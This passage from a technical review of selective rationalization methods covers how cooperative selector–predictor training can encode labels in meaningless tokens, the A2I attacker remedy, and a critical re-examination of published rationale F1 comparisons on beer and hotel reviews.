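INVRAT, Inter-RAT and the other causal methods try to avoid selecting text that correlates with the label in the dataset. But a selector can also make a token predict the label when the two are unrelated in the dataset. Liu and colleagues study this problem in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, RNP selected only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance and still predicted the label correctly. They admit that they cherry-picked the example, but the mechanism is general.

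### How a full stop becomes a clue

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and every review contains both full stops and commas. The selector can keep only one token per review. Early in training, it happens to keep a full stop in 800 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive |
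|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains a full stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Selector keeps a full stop | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Selector keeps a comma | 200 | 800 | 20% |

A full stop in the text carries no information about the label, but the token that the selector keeps carries 0.28 bits. The predictor receives only the kept tokens, so it learns that the label is positive with probability 0.8 when the kept token is a full stop. This estimate matches the true frequency in its training data.

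The selector then learns from the predictor. In a positive review, the cross-entropy is now 0.22 nats if the selector keeps a full stop and 1.61 if it keeps a comma, so training pushes the selector to keep full stops in more of the positive reviews. The full stop then becomes a better clue to the positive label, which raises the predictor's confidence. This process can continue until the punctuation perfectly encodes the label, a result called degeneration.

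Liu and colleagues trace the problem to an approximation that earlier work had overlooked. Researchers treated the pairs of rationale and label as samples from $P(Z,Y)$, although a particular selector $g$ produced them, so they are really samples from $P(Z,Y \mid g)$. If $T$ is a meaningless pattern, then

$$Y \perp T \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad Y \perp T \mid g$$

In the example, $P(Y=1 \mid T=\text{full stop})$ is 0.5, but $P(Y=1 \mid Z=\text{full stop}, g)$ is 0.8.

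The notation is a little loose. A trained selector is a fixed function, and conditioning on something fixed doesn't change a probability. What changes is the event: "the text contains a full stop" becomes "the selector kept the full stop". Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this distinction exact. Let $x_v$ be the tokens at the positions $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some rationales that it actually produces,

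$$Y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

Someone who already knows the kept words can still learn about the label from the fact that the selector kept them. Puli and colleagues imagine a medical system that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact is related to the diagnosis, but a predictor given the system's choice can be as accurate as one given the whole record.

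### Mask correlation

In their 2023 paper on MCD, Liu and colleagues had already described degeneration as a kind of spurious correlation. They called it mask correlation, to distinguish it from feature correlation, which is present in the dataset before any selector sees it. Their graph for the hyphen in the "stale cereal grains" review is a fork:

hyphen kept or dropped ← aroma text → aroma label

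The selector keeps or drops the hyphen based on the aroma text, which also determines the label. Conditioning on the aroma text blocks this path between the hyphen and the label, so MCD should in principle handle both kinds of correlation.

The 2025 paper draws a different graph. Each training step changes the selector's parameters using both the selected token and the label, so the parameters are a collider:

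selected token → selector's parameters ← label

Conditioning on the trained selector links token and label even if they were independent before. This argument covers only the training reviews, because new reviews did not affect the parameters. The fork also applies to new reviews. An experiment therefore has to test new reviews to distinguish a working code from a correlation found only in the training set.

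### A predictor trained on random tokens

The experiment that prompted the 2025 paper used the decorrelated aroma reviews. Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the selector's objective and trained it only to keep 10 per cent of the tokens, so its selections were effectively random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts.

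To check whether the random tokens contained real evidence about aroma, they gave the same tokens to the full-text predictor, which was right only about 58 per cent of the time. They concluded that the first predictor was using meaningless patterns to predict the label.

That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment doesn't show that the selector created the patterns. Nothing in this selector's training rewarded it for choosing different tokens in positive and negative reviews. Liu and colleagues also report that the predictor did badly on validation reviews, where a code like the one with full stops would still work. Memorisation is a simpler explanation, because a network can learn the label of each fragment. Ten per cent of an average aroma review is about 14 tokens, and that combination is unlikely to occur in any other review.

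Memorisation would also explain why training a predictor on random selections from appearance reviews failed. Liu and colleagues drew a new selection for each of 300 epochs, and a predictor can't memorise fragments that keep changing. They blamed the large share of irrelevant tokens, but the tokens in the aroma experiment were presumably just as irrelevant.

The 58 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, warn that a model trained on complete inputs may behave unpredictably on masked ones, which come from a different distribution. Some of the fragments may have contained evidence about aroma that the full-text predictor could not use.

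Jethani and colleagues show more clearly that a selector can pass the answer to the predictor. They trained L2X, which also trains a selector and a predictor together, to classify images of handwritten digits from a single pixel per image. It reached 96 per cent accuracy. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the predictor must have relied on which pixel the selector chose.

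They also prove that such codes can be optimal for the training objective. The optimum selects at most one feature per example when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises every additional selected feature. For positive and negative reviews, a text needs only two tokens to meet the second condition.

Their remedy is to train the predictor on masks chosen independently of the input. In EVAL-X, their evaluation method, a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. The mask then carries no information about the label, so the predictor learns only from the visible features. In the full-stop example, it would give a full stop a probability of 0.5, so the selector would gain nothing by using a code. The failed experiment with appearance reviews suggests that training on random masks is difficult when only a small part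 of a text is relevant and the random selections are short.

### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues keep the predictor's usual training and add a third network, the attacker, which has the same structure as the selector. It looks for tokens that make the predictor give the wrong answer. They call the method A2I, short for "attack to inspection and instruction". For a batch of reviews with two possible labels, training works as follows:

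1. The selector chooses a rationale $Z$ from each review, and the attacker chooses another set of tokens, $Z_A$, from the same review.
2. The predictor classifies both.
3. The program adjusts the selector and the predictor to make the prediction from $Z$ more accurate, as in RNP.
4. In the same update, it adjusts the predictor, but not the attacker, to give each label a probability of 0.5 when it reads $Z_A$.
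5. The program freezes the selector and the predictor, then adjusts the attacker so that the predictor assigns the opposite label to $Z_A$.

The two additional losses are

$$\text{attacker: } H_c\big(1-Y,\, \hat{P}(Y \mid Z_A)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{predictor: } H_c\big([0.5,\, 0.5],\, \hat{P}(Y \mid Z_A)\big)$$

where $H_c$ is cross-entropy. With more than two classes, the attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong class and the predictor learns to give all classes equal probability. The attacker has a penalty on length but none on continuity, because meaningless patterns are often scattered through the text.

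If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with positive labels, the attacker can fool it by selecting full stops from negative reviews, where they are just as common. Step 4 then trains the predictor not to rely on them. Praise for a beer's aroma is harder to find in a review with a negative aroma label, so the attacker has less text it can use to fool the predictor.

### Reviews that contain both praise and criticism

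Some negative reviews contain genuine praise, and the attacker can select it. The predictor then learns to give an uncertain output for words that are good evidence of a positive review. Liu and colleagues show that this does limited damage as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews that contain praise and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews that do. Suppose that the two classes are the same size, that the selector finds the praise in the positive reviews, and that the attacker finds it in the negative ones. Each positive review pulls the predictor towards 1 and each attack pulls it towards 0.5, so its best output for praise is

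$$\frac{P_1 + 0.5\,P_2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

If $P_1 \ge P_2$, the output is at least 0.75, so the predictor still treats praise as positive, but with less confidence. For example, if every positive review and 20 per cent of negative reviews contain praise, the output is 0.92.

The same formula shows how much A2I protects against a code. Full stops occur in every review, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 1, and if the selector has built a perfect code from them, the predictor's output is exactly 0.75, still well above the 0.5 that would favour neither class. But the attacker raises the loss from zero to 0.09 nats for praise and to 0.29 for the full stop, so the selector can lower its loss by abandoning the code for real evidence.

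Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack may even help when a review praises one aspect of a beer and criticises another. If the appearance label is positive, the attacker will select the complaint about taste, and the predictor will learn that complaints about taste are irrelevant to appearance.

This effect looks small for correlations already in the data. In the toy beer graph, a predictor that reads only palate text gives a positive aroma label a probability of 0.756 when that text praises the palate. If the attacker selects such praise from every negative review that contains it, the probability falls only to 0.706. For aroma text, it falls from 0.9 to 0.864. Palate text remains a useful clue because A2I penalises words according to how often they occur under the wrong label, whether or not they cause the right one.

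### How often the attacks succeed

An attack succeeds when the predictor assigns the opposite label to the attacker's tokens. Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alongside the other networks and measured its success rate on the three decorrelated beer datasets. They describe the rate against ordinary RNP, where the predictor skipped step 4, as "remarkably high", but they show it only as curves and give no number. Against the full method, the rate was about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

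The lower rate suggests that no code based on full stops survived. If one had, the predictor would still have given the full stop a probability of 0.75, and the attacker could have fooled it in every negative review. But the rate may also be lower because this attacker was not very good. A harder test would freeze the finished predictor and train a new attacker against it.

The high rate against RNP is more ambiguous. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But an attacker allowed to select a fifth of a review can often find real criticism in a positive one, especially in data where the ratings for different aspects tend to disagree. A person who saw only those words might well choose the wrong label too. Examining the attacker's selections would help distinguish the two explanations.

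### Starting from a bad selector

The FR paper's test with a skewed selector gives better evidence because it measures both accuracy and rationales on reviews that the networks haven't seen. Liu and colleagues pre-trained the selector to signal a review's label by keeping or dropping the first token, then began joint training. They used the decorrelated palate reviews and four degrees of skew, set by how often this choice matched the label.

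Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with MCD. The table gives rationale F1 in per cent. The figures for RNP and FR come from the earlier paper.

| Target match between first-token choice and label | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 65.5 | 67.0 | – |
| 60% | 43.9 | 59.6 | – |
| 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 |

RNP and FR performed about equally well from an ordinary start, so the differences in the lower rows come mainly from how well each method recovers. RNP's scores collapsed between 65 and 70 per cent. FR lost 16 points at the strongest skew, while MCD's scores hardly changed. At 65 per cent, FR was slightly ahead of MCD.

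At the strongest skew, RNP produced the worst rationales but the most accurate predictions. It classified 87.6 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for FR and 84.2 per cent for MCD. Only 8.1 per cent of the tokens it selected were in the human highlights, which is worse than random selection, since the highlights cover 12.4 per cent of the text.

RNP's accuracy was also well above the 75.5 per cent that the first-token code could have given at the start. Joint training must have made the code more reliable or added other clues to it, as in the full-stop example, where each network's adjustment reinforced the other's.

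MCD's criterion doesn't rule out a perfect code, so its stability probably comes from training its predictor on full texts. Every full text includes its first token, whatever the label, so the predictor learns that the token's presence doesn't indicate the label. FR's predictor doesn't learn to classify full texts, which may be why FR recovered less well.

### What causal methods leave uncorrected

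According to the 2025 paper, correlations of this kind make previous causal methods ineffective because those methods cover only causal relationships in the raw data. This criticism is fair for several of them. A perfect code passes INVRAT's invariance test, and Plyler and Chi had to screen out codes separately. CR's causal score can be high for a full stop that works as a code, just as it can be for planted punctuation.

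Results for Inter-RAT are consistent with this. On the correlated beer data, Liu and colleagues list higher rationale F1 for Inter-RAT than for RNP in all nine comparisons. On the decorrelated data, where there is less feature correlation to remove, they found Inter-RAT ahead in only two of nine. Tuning may explain part of this reversal, because the RNP scores on the correlated data come from Inter-RAT's own authors and those on the decorrelated data don't.

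The claim is too broad because it doesn't fit MCD, which its inventors present as a causal method and which performed best with the skewed selector. A2I's experiments didn't include MCD. The two kinds of correction are also compatible. A2I needs only a predictor to attack, so researchers could add it to INVRAT or Inter-RAT, although so far Liu and colleagues have added it only to RNP and FR.

A case is harder when the selected words are meaningful and the choice between them carries extra information. Puli and colleagues construct an abstract example that is easy to adapt to beer reviews. Suppose a review describes the unrelated aromas of a pale ale and a stout, and its title names the beer the label applies to. The label matches the remark about that beer with probability 0.9. The selector reads the title, keeps the remark about that beer and drops everything else.

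Given only praise for the pale ale, the label is positive with probability 0.7, because half the time the label is for the stout. The probability rises to 0.9 if the selector has kept that praise. The title helps determine the label, so by MCD's theorem it belongs in the rationale, yet MCD's loss is already zero without it. MRD gives the selection the maximum reward, because the title and the remark about the other beer don't predict the label. A2I also helps little here, because nothing in the rationale is meaningless.

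*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this feature leakage, because the selection reveals the value of a feature that the selector left out. In label leakage, the selection reveals the label, as with the full stops. The paper reports that no existing method of this kind could guarantee selections free of such leaks. Whether the two-beer selection is a bad explanation is debatable. A person asked to highlight the reason for the label might well choose the same remark, but someone who saw only that remark would not know why the other beer didn't count.

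## Which method finds better rationales

In the papers that introduce them, causal methods nearly always get a higher rationale F1 than RNP, the plain form of cooperative training. The size of the gap depends largely on how well RNP was trained. This is clearest on the correlated reviews of beer appearance, with a selector that keeps about 10 per cent of the tokens.

In the 2023 paper that introduced MCD, Liu and colleagues listed F1 scores of 23.6 per cent for RNP, 36.2 for INVRAT, 52.6 for FR, 54.6 for Inter-RAT and 63.9 for MCD. Every causal method beat RNP by at least 12 points. In their 2024 paper on MRD, they listed RNP at 60.0. The scores for INVRAT and Inter-RAT stayed the same, so both were now behind RNP, and MRD led RNP by less than 6 points, at 65.7.

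### Two scores for the same method

The lower RNP score came from Yue and colleagues, who invented Inter-RAT. In 2023, Liu and colleagues copied that score along with those for INVRAT and Inter-RAT, and ran FR and MCD themselves. Their 2024 paper copies the INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores from the same source and repeats the 2023 scores for MCD. It doesn't give a source for the new RNP scores, but Liu and colleagues almost certainly trained RNP themselves this time, because the scores have standard deviations and RNP now keeps 11.3 per cent of the tokens instead of exactly 10.

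Neither paper discusses the 36-point difference. RNP has few parts to adjust, so the obvious possible causes are differences in the learning rate, the penalty weights and when training stopped. The training data may also have differed. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while Yue and colleagues describe data with far more positive labels than negative ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that copying results is fairer because some methods need very careful tuning. That makes sense for Inter-RAT, whose inventors had good reason to tune it well, but they had less reason to tune RNP, a competing method.

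The change affects all three beer aspects at all three sparsity levels (10, 20 and 30 per cent). Over these nine comparisons, RNP's average score rises from 32.0 to 55.8. The other methods average 41.0 for INVRAT, 49.7 for Inter-RAT, 53.8 for both FR and NIR, 62.8 for MCD and 65.2 for MRD. MCD's average lead over RNP shrinks from 30.8 points to 7.0. The retrained RNP beats INVRAT in all nine comparisons and Inter-RAT in eight. It also beats FR in six, although FR is meant to fix RNP and the same group ran both.

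This means that the published advantage of INVRAT and Inter-RAT over RNP can't count as evidence that removing spurious correlations produces better rationales. It doesn't show that the two methods are worse than cooperative training, because nobody has retrained them on these data with whatever settings helped RNP, and they might improve as much.

The table gives the settings for the main scores, with standard deviations in brackets where the papers report them. The three score columns are for appearance, aroma and palate in the beer data, and for location, service and cleanliness in the hotel data. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a small network that processes a text one word at a time. A dash under "Runs" means that the papers in the last column don't report the number of runs for that score.

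| Data | Method | Appearance or location | Aroma or service | Palate or cleanliness | Encoder | Sparsity | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, correlated | RNP, older scores | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | GRU | 10% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2023) from the Inter-RAT paper |
| Beer, correlated | INVRAT | 36.2 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (1.0) | GRU | 10% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2024) from the Inter-RAT paper |
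| Beer, correlated | Inter-RAT | 54.6 (0.7) | 51.1 (0.8) | 40.2 (0.5) | GRU | 10% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2024) from the Inter-RAT paper |
| Beer, correlated | FR | 52.6 | 52.1 | 42.3 | GRU | 10% | – | Liu and colleagues (2023) |
| Beer, correlated | NIR | 59.2 (1.8) | 57.2 (4.4) | 23.1 (18.6) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Beer, correlated | RNP, retrained | 60.0 (1.2) | 43.5 (21.7) | 52.4 (1.2) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
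| Beer, correlated | MCD | 63.9 (1.2) | 65.8 (0.8) | 53.1 (1.9) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2023), deviations from 2024 |
| Beer, correlated | MRD | 65.7 (1.1) | 68.1 (1.9) | 63.5 (1.9) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Hotel | Inter-RAT | 36.4 (1.4) | 32.4 (0.8) | 33.4 (0.7) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Hotel | RNP, retrained | 51.4 (1.0) | 43.1 (0.5) | 35.6 (0.4) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
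| Hotel | NIR | 50.8 (1.0) | 43.3 (1.4) | 37.6 (0.6) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Hotel | MCD | 52.7 (2.4) | 44.7 (1.3) | 35.9 (0.4) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Hotel | MRD | 54.4 (1.6) | 46.3 (1.5) | 36.6 (0.5) | GRU | 10% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2024) |
| Hotel | RNP, older scores | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 | GRU | 10% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2025) from the FR paper |
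| Hotel | RNP with A2I | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Hotel | FR | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 | GRU | 10% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2025) from the FR paper |
| Hotel | FR with A2I | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Beer, decorrelated | RNP | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Beer, decorrelated | RNP with A2I | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
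| Beer, decorrelated | FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Beer, decorrelated | FR with A2I | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | GRU | 10% | 1 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Beer, decorrelated, short | FR, first settings | 23.7 (1.1) | 28.0 (1.9) | 22.4 (1.6) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beer, decorrelated, short | FR, lower learning rate | 26.3 (2.3) | 35.4 (0.9) | 31.8 (2.7) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
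| Beer, decorrelated, short | CR | 28.0 (1.2) | 39.0 (4.1) | 26.5 (1.2) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same, planted marks | FR, first settings | – | 27.0 (2.7) | 21.7 (4.3) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same, planted marks | FR, lower learning rate | – | 42.7 (0.9) | 34.7 (0.8) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same, planted marks | CR | – | 37.8 (2.1) | 23.8 (3.3) | BERT | 10% | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
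| Beer, decorrelated | RNP | 72.3 | – | – | GRU | near 18.5% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2023) from the FR paper |
| Beer, decorrelated | FR | 82.8 | – | – | GRU | near 18.5% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2023) from the FR paper |
| Beer, decorrelated | MCD | 80.1 | – | – | GRU | near 18.5% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2023) |
| Beer, decorrelated | RNP | 14.7 | – | – | BERT | near 18.5% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2023) from the FR paper |
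| Beer, decorrelated | FR | 29.8 | – | – | BERT | near 18.5% | – | Copied by Liu and colleagues (2023) from the FR paper |
| Beer, decorrelated | MCD | 87.1 | – | – | BERT | near 18.5% | 5 | Liu and colleagues (2023) |
| Beer, decorrelated | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 | Llama | no limit | – | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Beer, decorrelated | Llama 3.1, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 | Llama | no limit | – | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
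| Hotel | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 46.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 | Llama | no limit | – | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Hotel | Llama 3.1, two examples | 51.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 | Llama | no limit | – | Liu and colleagues (2025) |

RNP's average for aroma in the correlated data includes at least one failed run. The standard deviation is 21.7 points, compared with 1.2 for appearance and for palate. Four runs at about 54 and one at zero would give roughly this average and spread. If that is what happened, RNP's successful runs were still about 11 points behind MCD, and the failed run accounts for the rest of MCD's 22-point lead.

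For palate, MCD and the retrained RNP are level, and only MRD is clearly ahead. Its 10.4-point lead over MCD is the largest gain over a competitor highlighted in the 2024 paper. But a small technical choice within one method can matter as much as the choice between two methods. Liu and colleagues had also tested a version of MCD that measures the difference between predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It scored 58.0 on palate, which cuts MRD's lead to 5.5 points, and 65.9 on appearance, slightly above MRD. On aroma at 20 per cent sparsity, it scored 66.2, below the retrained RNP's 67.7.

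### The highest possible score

Some of these scores are closer to the maximum than they look. In the short beer reviews that Zhang and colleagues used, people highlighted 19.2 per cent of the tokens for appearance. A selector that keeps 10 per cent can cover at most 10/19.2 of them, so recall can't exceed 52.1 per cent. Even if every selected token is correct, F1 is at most

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.521}{1 + 0.521} \approx 0.685$$

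More generally, if the selector keeps a share $s$ of the tokens and people highlighted a share $h$, the ceiling is

$$F1_{\max} = \frac{2\min(s,h)}{s+h}$$

In the correlated appearance reviews, people highlighted 18.5 per cent of the text ($h$), so a rationale at 10 per cent sparsity can reach an F1 of at most 70.2. MRD scores 65.7, which leaves little room for improvement at that sparsity. The ceiling is higher for aroma (78.1) and palate (89.3), where people highlighted less.

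The ceiling also makes good methods look more alike than they are. When a selector keeps less text than people highlighted, its F1 divided by its ceiling equals its precision. For the appearance aspect, precision was 94.2 per cent for MCD, 93.6 for MRD, 79.2 for the retrained RNP, 66.0 for Inter-RAT and 42.6 for INVRAT. About 21 per cent of the text RNP selected was outside the highlights, compared with about 6 per cent for MCD. RNP kept slightly more text than MCD, 11.3 per cent against 9.5, which narrowed the gap in F1. MCD's advantage over well-trained RNP on this aspect is therefore larger than the 3.9-point difference in F1 suggests.

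By the same formula, scores fall when a selector keeps too much text. People highlighted only 8.5 per cent of the text for hotel location, so the highest possible F1 drops from 91.9 when the selector keeps 10 per cent of the text to 44.2 when it keeps 30 per cent. Over the same range, MRD's recall rises from 58.2 to 88.0 per cent, but its F1 drops from 54.4 to 39.5 because the larger selection has to include more words that people did not highlight.

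### Smaller differences on hotel reviews

On the hotel data, the retrained RNP nearly catches up with MCD. At 10 per cent sparsity, MCD leads by 1.3 points for location, 1.6 for service and 0.3 for cleanliness, which is small next to standard deviations of up to 2.4. MRD leads RNP by 3.0, 3.2 and 1.0 points. The best score for cleanliness belongs to NIR, which adds noise to the rationale during training and has no causal criterion. (The 2024 paper prints MRD's 36.6 in bold as the best, although NIR's 37.6 is in the same column.)

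Inter-RAT scores lower than RNP on all three hotel aspects, by 15.0, 10.7 and 2.2 points. This is better evidence against Inter-RAT than the beer comparison, because Liu and colleagues apparently ran both methods themselves, but they may not have tuned them equally. In 2025, they wrote that Inter-RAT's training was very unstable and that they had kept its original settings except those for sparsity. INVRAT has no hotel scores because the group didn't divide the hotel reviews into environments.

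RNP is much less reliable when it has to select 30 per cent of a hotel review. Its F1 is 28.2 for location and 21.1 for service, with standard deviations of 13.7 and 11.9. MRD scores 39.5 and 35.8 with deviations of about 1. MRD's advantage is largest where RNP's training sometimes fails, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from more stable training. The stability may be due to MRD's criterion, or to a predictor that trains on nearly complete reviews.

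An old RNP score also inflated MCD's lead in the hotel results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared MCD's score of 47.8 for service with RNP's 33.5, taken from the FR paper, and reported a lead of 14.3 points. In their 2024 comparison, the lead is 1.6 points.

### What A2I adds

Liu and colleagues added A2I's attacker, which looks for meaningless codes, to RNP and FR on the decorrelated beer reviews, again at three sparsity levels. F1 rose in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points for RNP and 3.0 for FR. The largest gains, 9.0 and 6.9 points, were for appearance at 10 per cent sparsity, and the smallest was 0.9, for RNP on palate at 20 per cent.

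All of these scores come from single runs with the same random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that improvement across so many datasets and sparsity levels can't be due to chance. The consistent improvement is good evidence that A2I helps on average, but not of how much it helps on any particular dataset. For example, RNP scored only 49.8 on decorrelated aroma reviews at 20 per cent sparsity, while the five-run average on the correlated aroma reviews was 67.7. An unlucky run may well explain the lower score, and would make A2I's improvement over RNP look larger than it is.

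On hotel reviews, the 2025 paper also uses the older RNP scores. A2I beats those by 4.6 points for location, 13.6 for service and 4.8 for cleanliness. It beats the retrained RNP from 2024 by 0.3, 4.0 and 0.8 points, and FR, whose scores are also copied, by 0.2, 2.9 and 0.7.

The results on decorrelated data also give a rough check on how much spurious text hurts cooperative training. RNP averages 56.8 over the nine beer comparisons on the decorrelated reviews and 55.8 on the correlated ones, a much smaller gain than expected if spurious text were its main problem. FR improves more, from 53.8 to 60.2. These results are only suggestive, because the training sets differ in size and each decorrelated score comes from one run, but they fit the idea that unreliable training accounts for a large part of RNP's errors.

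### A correction to the FR baseline

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own comparison and corrected it in the paper. They had given FR a higher learning rate than CR because FR lost accuracy at the lower rate, but then found that FR's rationales improve with a lower rate or fewer passes through the data.

The correction changes the result of the test with planted punctuation. With a lower learning rate, FR's F1 rises from 27.0 to 42.7 on aroma and from 21.7 to 34.7 on palate, putting it ahead of CR, which scores 37.8 and 23.8. But FR's accuracy falls from 84.5 to 65.3 per cent on aroma, far below CR's 85.0, and from 76.2 to 71.7 on palate, just below CR's 73.0.

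Halving the number of passes and keeping the original learning rate is a better compromise. FR then scores 39.0 on aroma with 78.0 per cent accuracy, and 32.6 on palate with 76.3 per cent. On palate, this version has better rationales and higher accuracy than CR. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the retuned FR selects the planted marks, so its higher F1 doesn't show that it avoids them more often.

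The correction matters less on ordinary reviews. CR still leads by 1.7 points on appearance and 3.6 on aroma, but FR leads by 5.3 on palate, where its accuracy also rises from 77.0 to 80.0 per cent. The retuned scores look more representative than the original ones, because Liu and colleagues got almost the same scores (26.4, 34.8 and 30.9) when they ran FR with BERT themselves two years later.

Which version of FR is the fair baseline depends on whether the person tuning it is supposed to have highlighted reviews or only class labels. Someone with only class labels can compare only accuracy and would keep FR's original settings for aroma, and in that case CR has the stronger case. Someone with even a small set of highlighted reviews would see that the lower learning rate gives much better rationales. A fair comparison would then need the same search over learning rates and training lengths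 for CR, but the correction covers only FR.

The usual penalty on scattered selections also had a large effect on every method. Zhang and colleagues first left it out because important codes in medical records are often far apart. When they added it for beer reviews, F1 rose by 4.4 to 11.6 points for all six methods on all three aspects. CR still scored highest, with 39.0 for appearance (2.3 points above the next-best method, INVRAT), 49.1 for aroma (7.9 above A2R) and 38.1 for palate (2.9 above VIB). The experiments that retuned FR did not include this penalty.

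### When a larger encoder makes things worse

Replacing the GRU with BERT can change which method scores highest. On decorrelated appearance reviews, when the methods use GRUs and select about as many tokens as people highlighted, FR scores 82.8, MCD 80.1 and RNP 72.3. With BERT, MCD rises to 87.1, while FR falls to 29.8 and RNP to 14.7.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with ELECTRA-small, another pre-trained language model. MCD scored 85.2 on appearance, 82.3 on aroma and 61.6 on palate, while FR scored 18.0, 56.7 and 11.3. The researchers suggest that large models overfit easily and that spurious correlations make this worse. Because these reviews are decorrelated, any such correlations would have to come mainly from the selector.

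Preventing the collapse with BERT doesn't require a causal criterion. Making the predictor learn more slowly, without changing RNP's objective, brought plain RNP to 85.0 on the same aspect with BERT, about 2 points below MCD. The collapse therefore looks like a training failure that several different repairs can prevent.

Liu and colleagues warn that results with pre-trained models are very sensitive to tuning, and ask researchers to test their claims on small models until someone understands why. Comparing results across papers supports this warning. Plain RNP with a GRU scores 48.8, 63.7 and 58.7 on the decorrelated reviews at 10 per cent sparsity. None of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' main BERT comparison, including CR, comes close on any aspect. Zhang and colleagues' reviews are shorter, but the share of highlighted text is almost the same, so the ceiling on scores can't explain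 the gap.

### F1 calculated in two ways

Scores from different papers can also differ because F1 is calculated in different ways. For aroma, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 60.3 per cent and a recall of 35.4 per cent for CR. The harmonic mean of these is 44.6, but the F1 in their table is 39.0. They probably calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the results, which gives a lower figure when precision and recall vary between reviews. The F1 scores that Liu and colleagues calculate match the harmonic mean of overall precision and recall.

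This affects two published comparisons. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that, with BERT, FR with A2I scored higher than CR on aroma, at 40.5 against 39.0. But CR has both higher precision (60.3 against 55.4) and higher recall (35.4 against 32.0). If both scores were calculated with the same formula, CR would lead by 4 points on aroma, while FR with A2I would still lead on appearance and palate.

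The 2024 paper reports that MRD with BERT beats CR by 15.6 points on appearance and 6.0 on aroma. Scoring both methods with the same formula reduces the leads to 13.3 and 3.2 points, and MRD's standard deviations in this test are 8.8 and 4.5. The two methods also appear to have been trained on different data. CR's scores come from short decorrelated reviews, whereas Liu and colleagues say they use the original correlated version of the dataset and mention no exception for this test.

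### A comparison with a language model

Liu and colleagues also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the decorrelated beer reviews and the hotel reviews. They fine-tuned one version on class labels alone and gave the other a prompt with two worked examples, a positive and a negative review, each with its rationale. The model wrote its rationale as text, and they did not limit its length because language models of this kind are poor at counting words.

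Judging by its precision and recall, the fine-tuned Llama selected about 10 per cent of the tokens for appearance, 11 for aroma and 9 for palate, so the right comparison for beer is with trained selectors at 10 per cent sparsity. Llama scores higher for appearance, with 60.2 against 57.8 for RNP with A2I. It trails FR with A2I by 7.1 points for aroma and 12.2 for palate, and even plain RNP beats it on those two aspects. The paper also counts the trained selectors' higher scores at 20 per cent sparsity as wins, such as 82.7 for appearance, but the highest possible score at that sparsity is about 96, compared with 70 at 10 per cent.

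The results on hotel reviews are also split. The better Llama version scores higher than FR with A2I for service (53.3 against 47.7) and cleanliness (41.1 against 39.4), but lower for location (51.6 against 57.3).

Two worked examples were too few for the beer reviews, where Llama scored between 15.7 and 20.6. One printed output suggests that it failed to follow the task more than it failed to find evidence. Given a label about appearance, Llama quoted praise for the balance of styles and the "nice bitter dry aftertaste", so it seems to have judged the review as a whole. Some answers were also in the wrong format, and Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to extract the quoted words. On two of the hotel tasks, about half of the fine-tuned model's answers didn't name a class, so the paper reports no accuracy for Llama.

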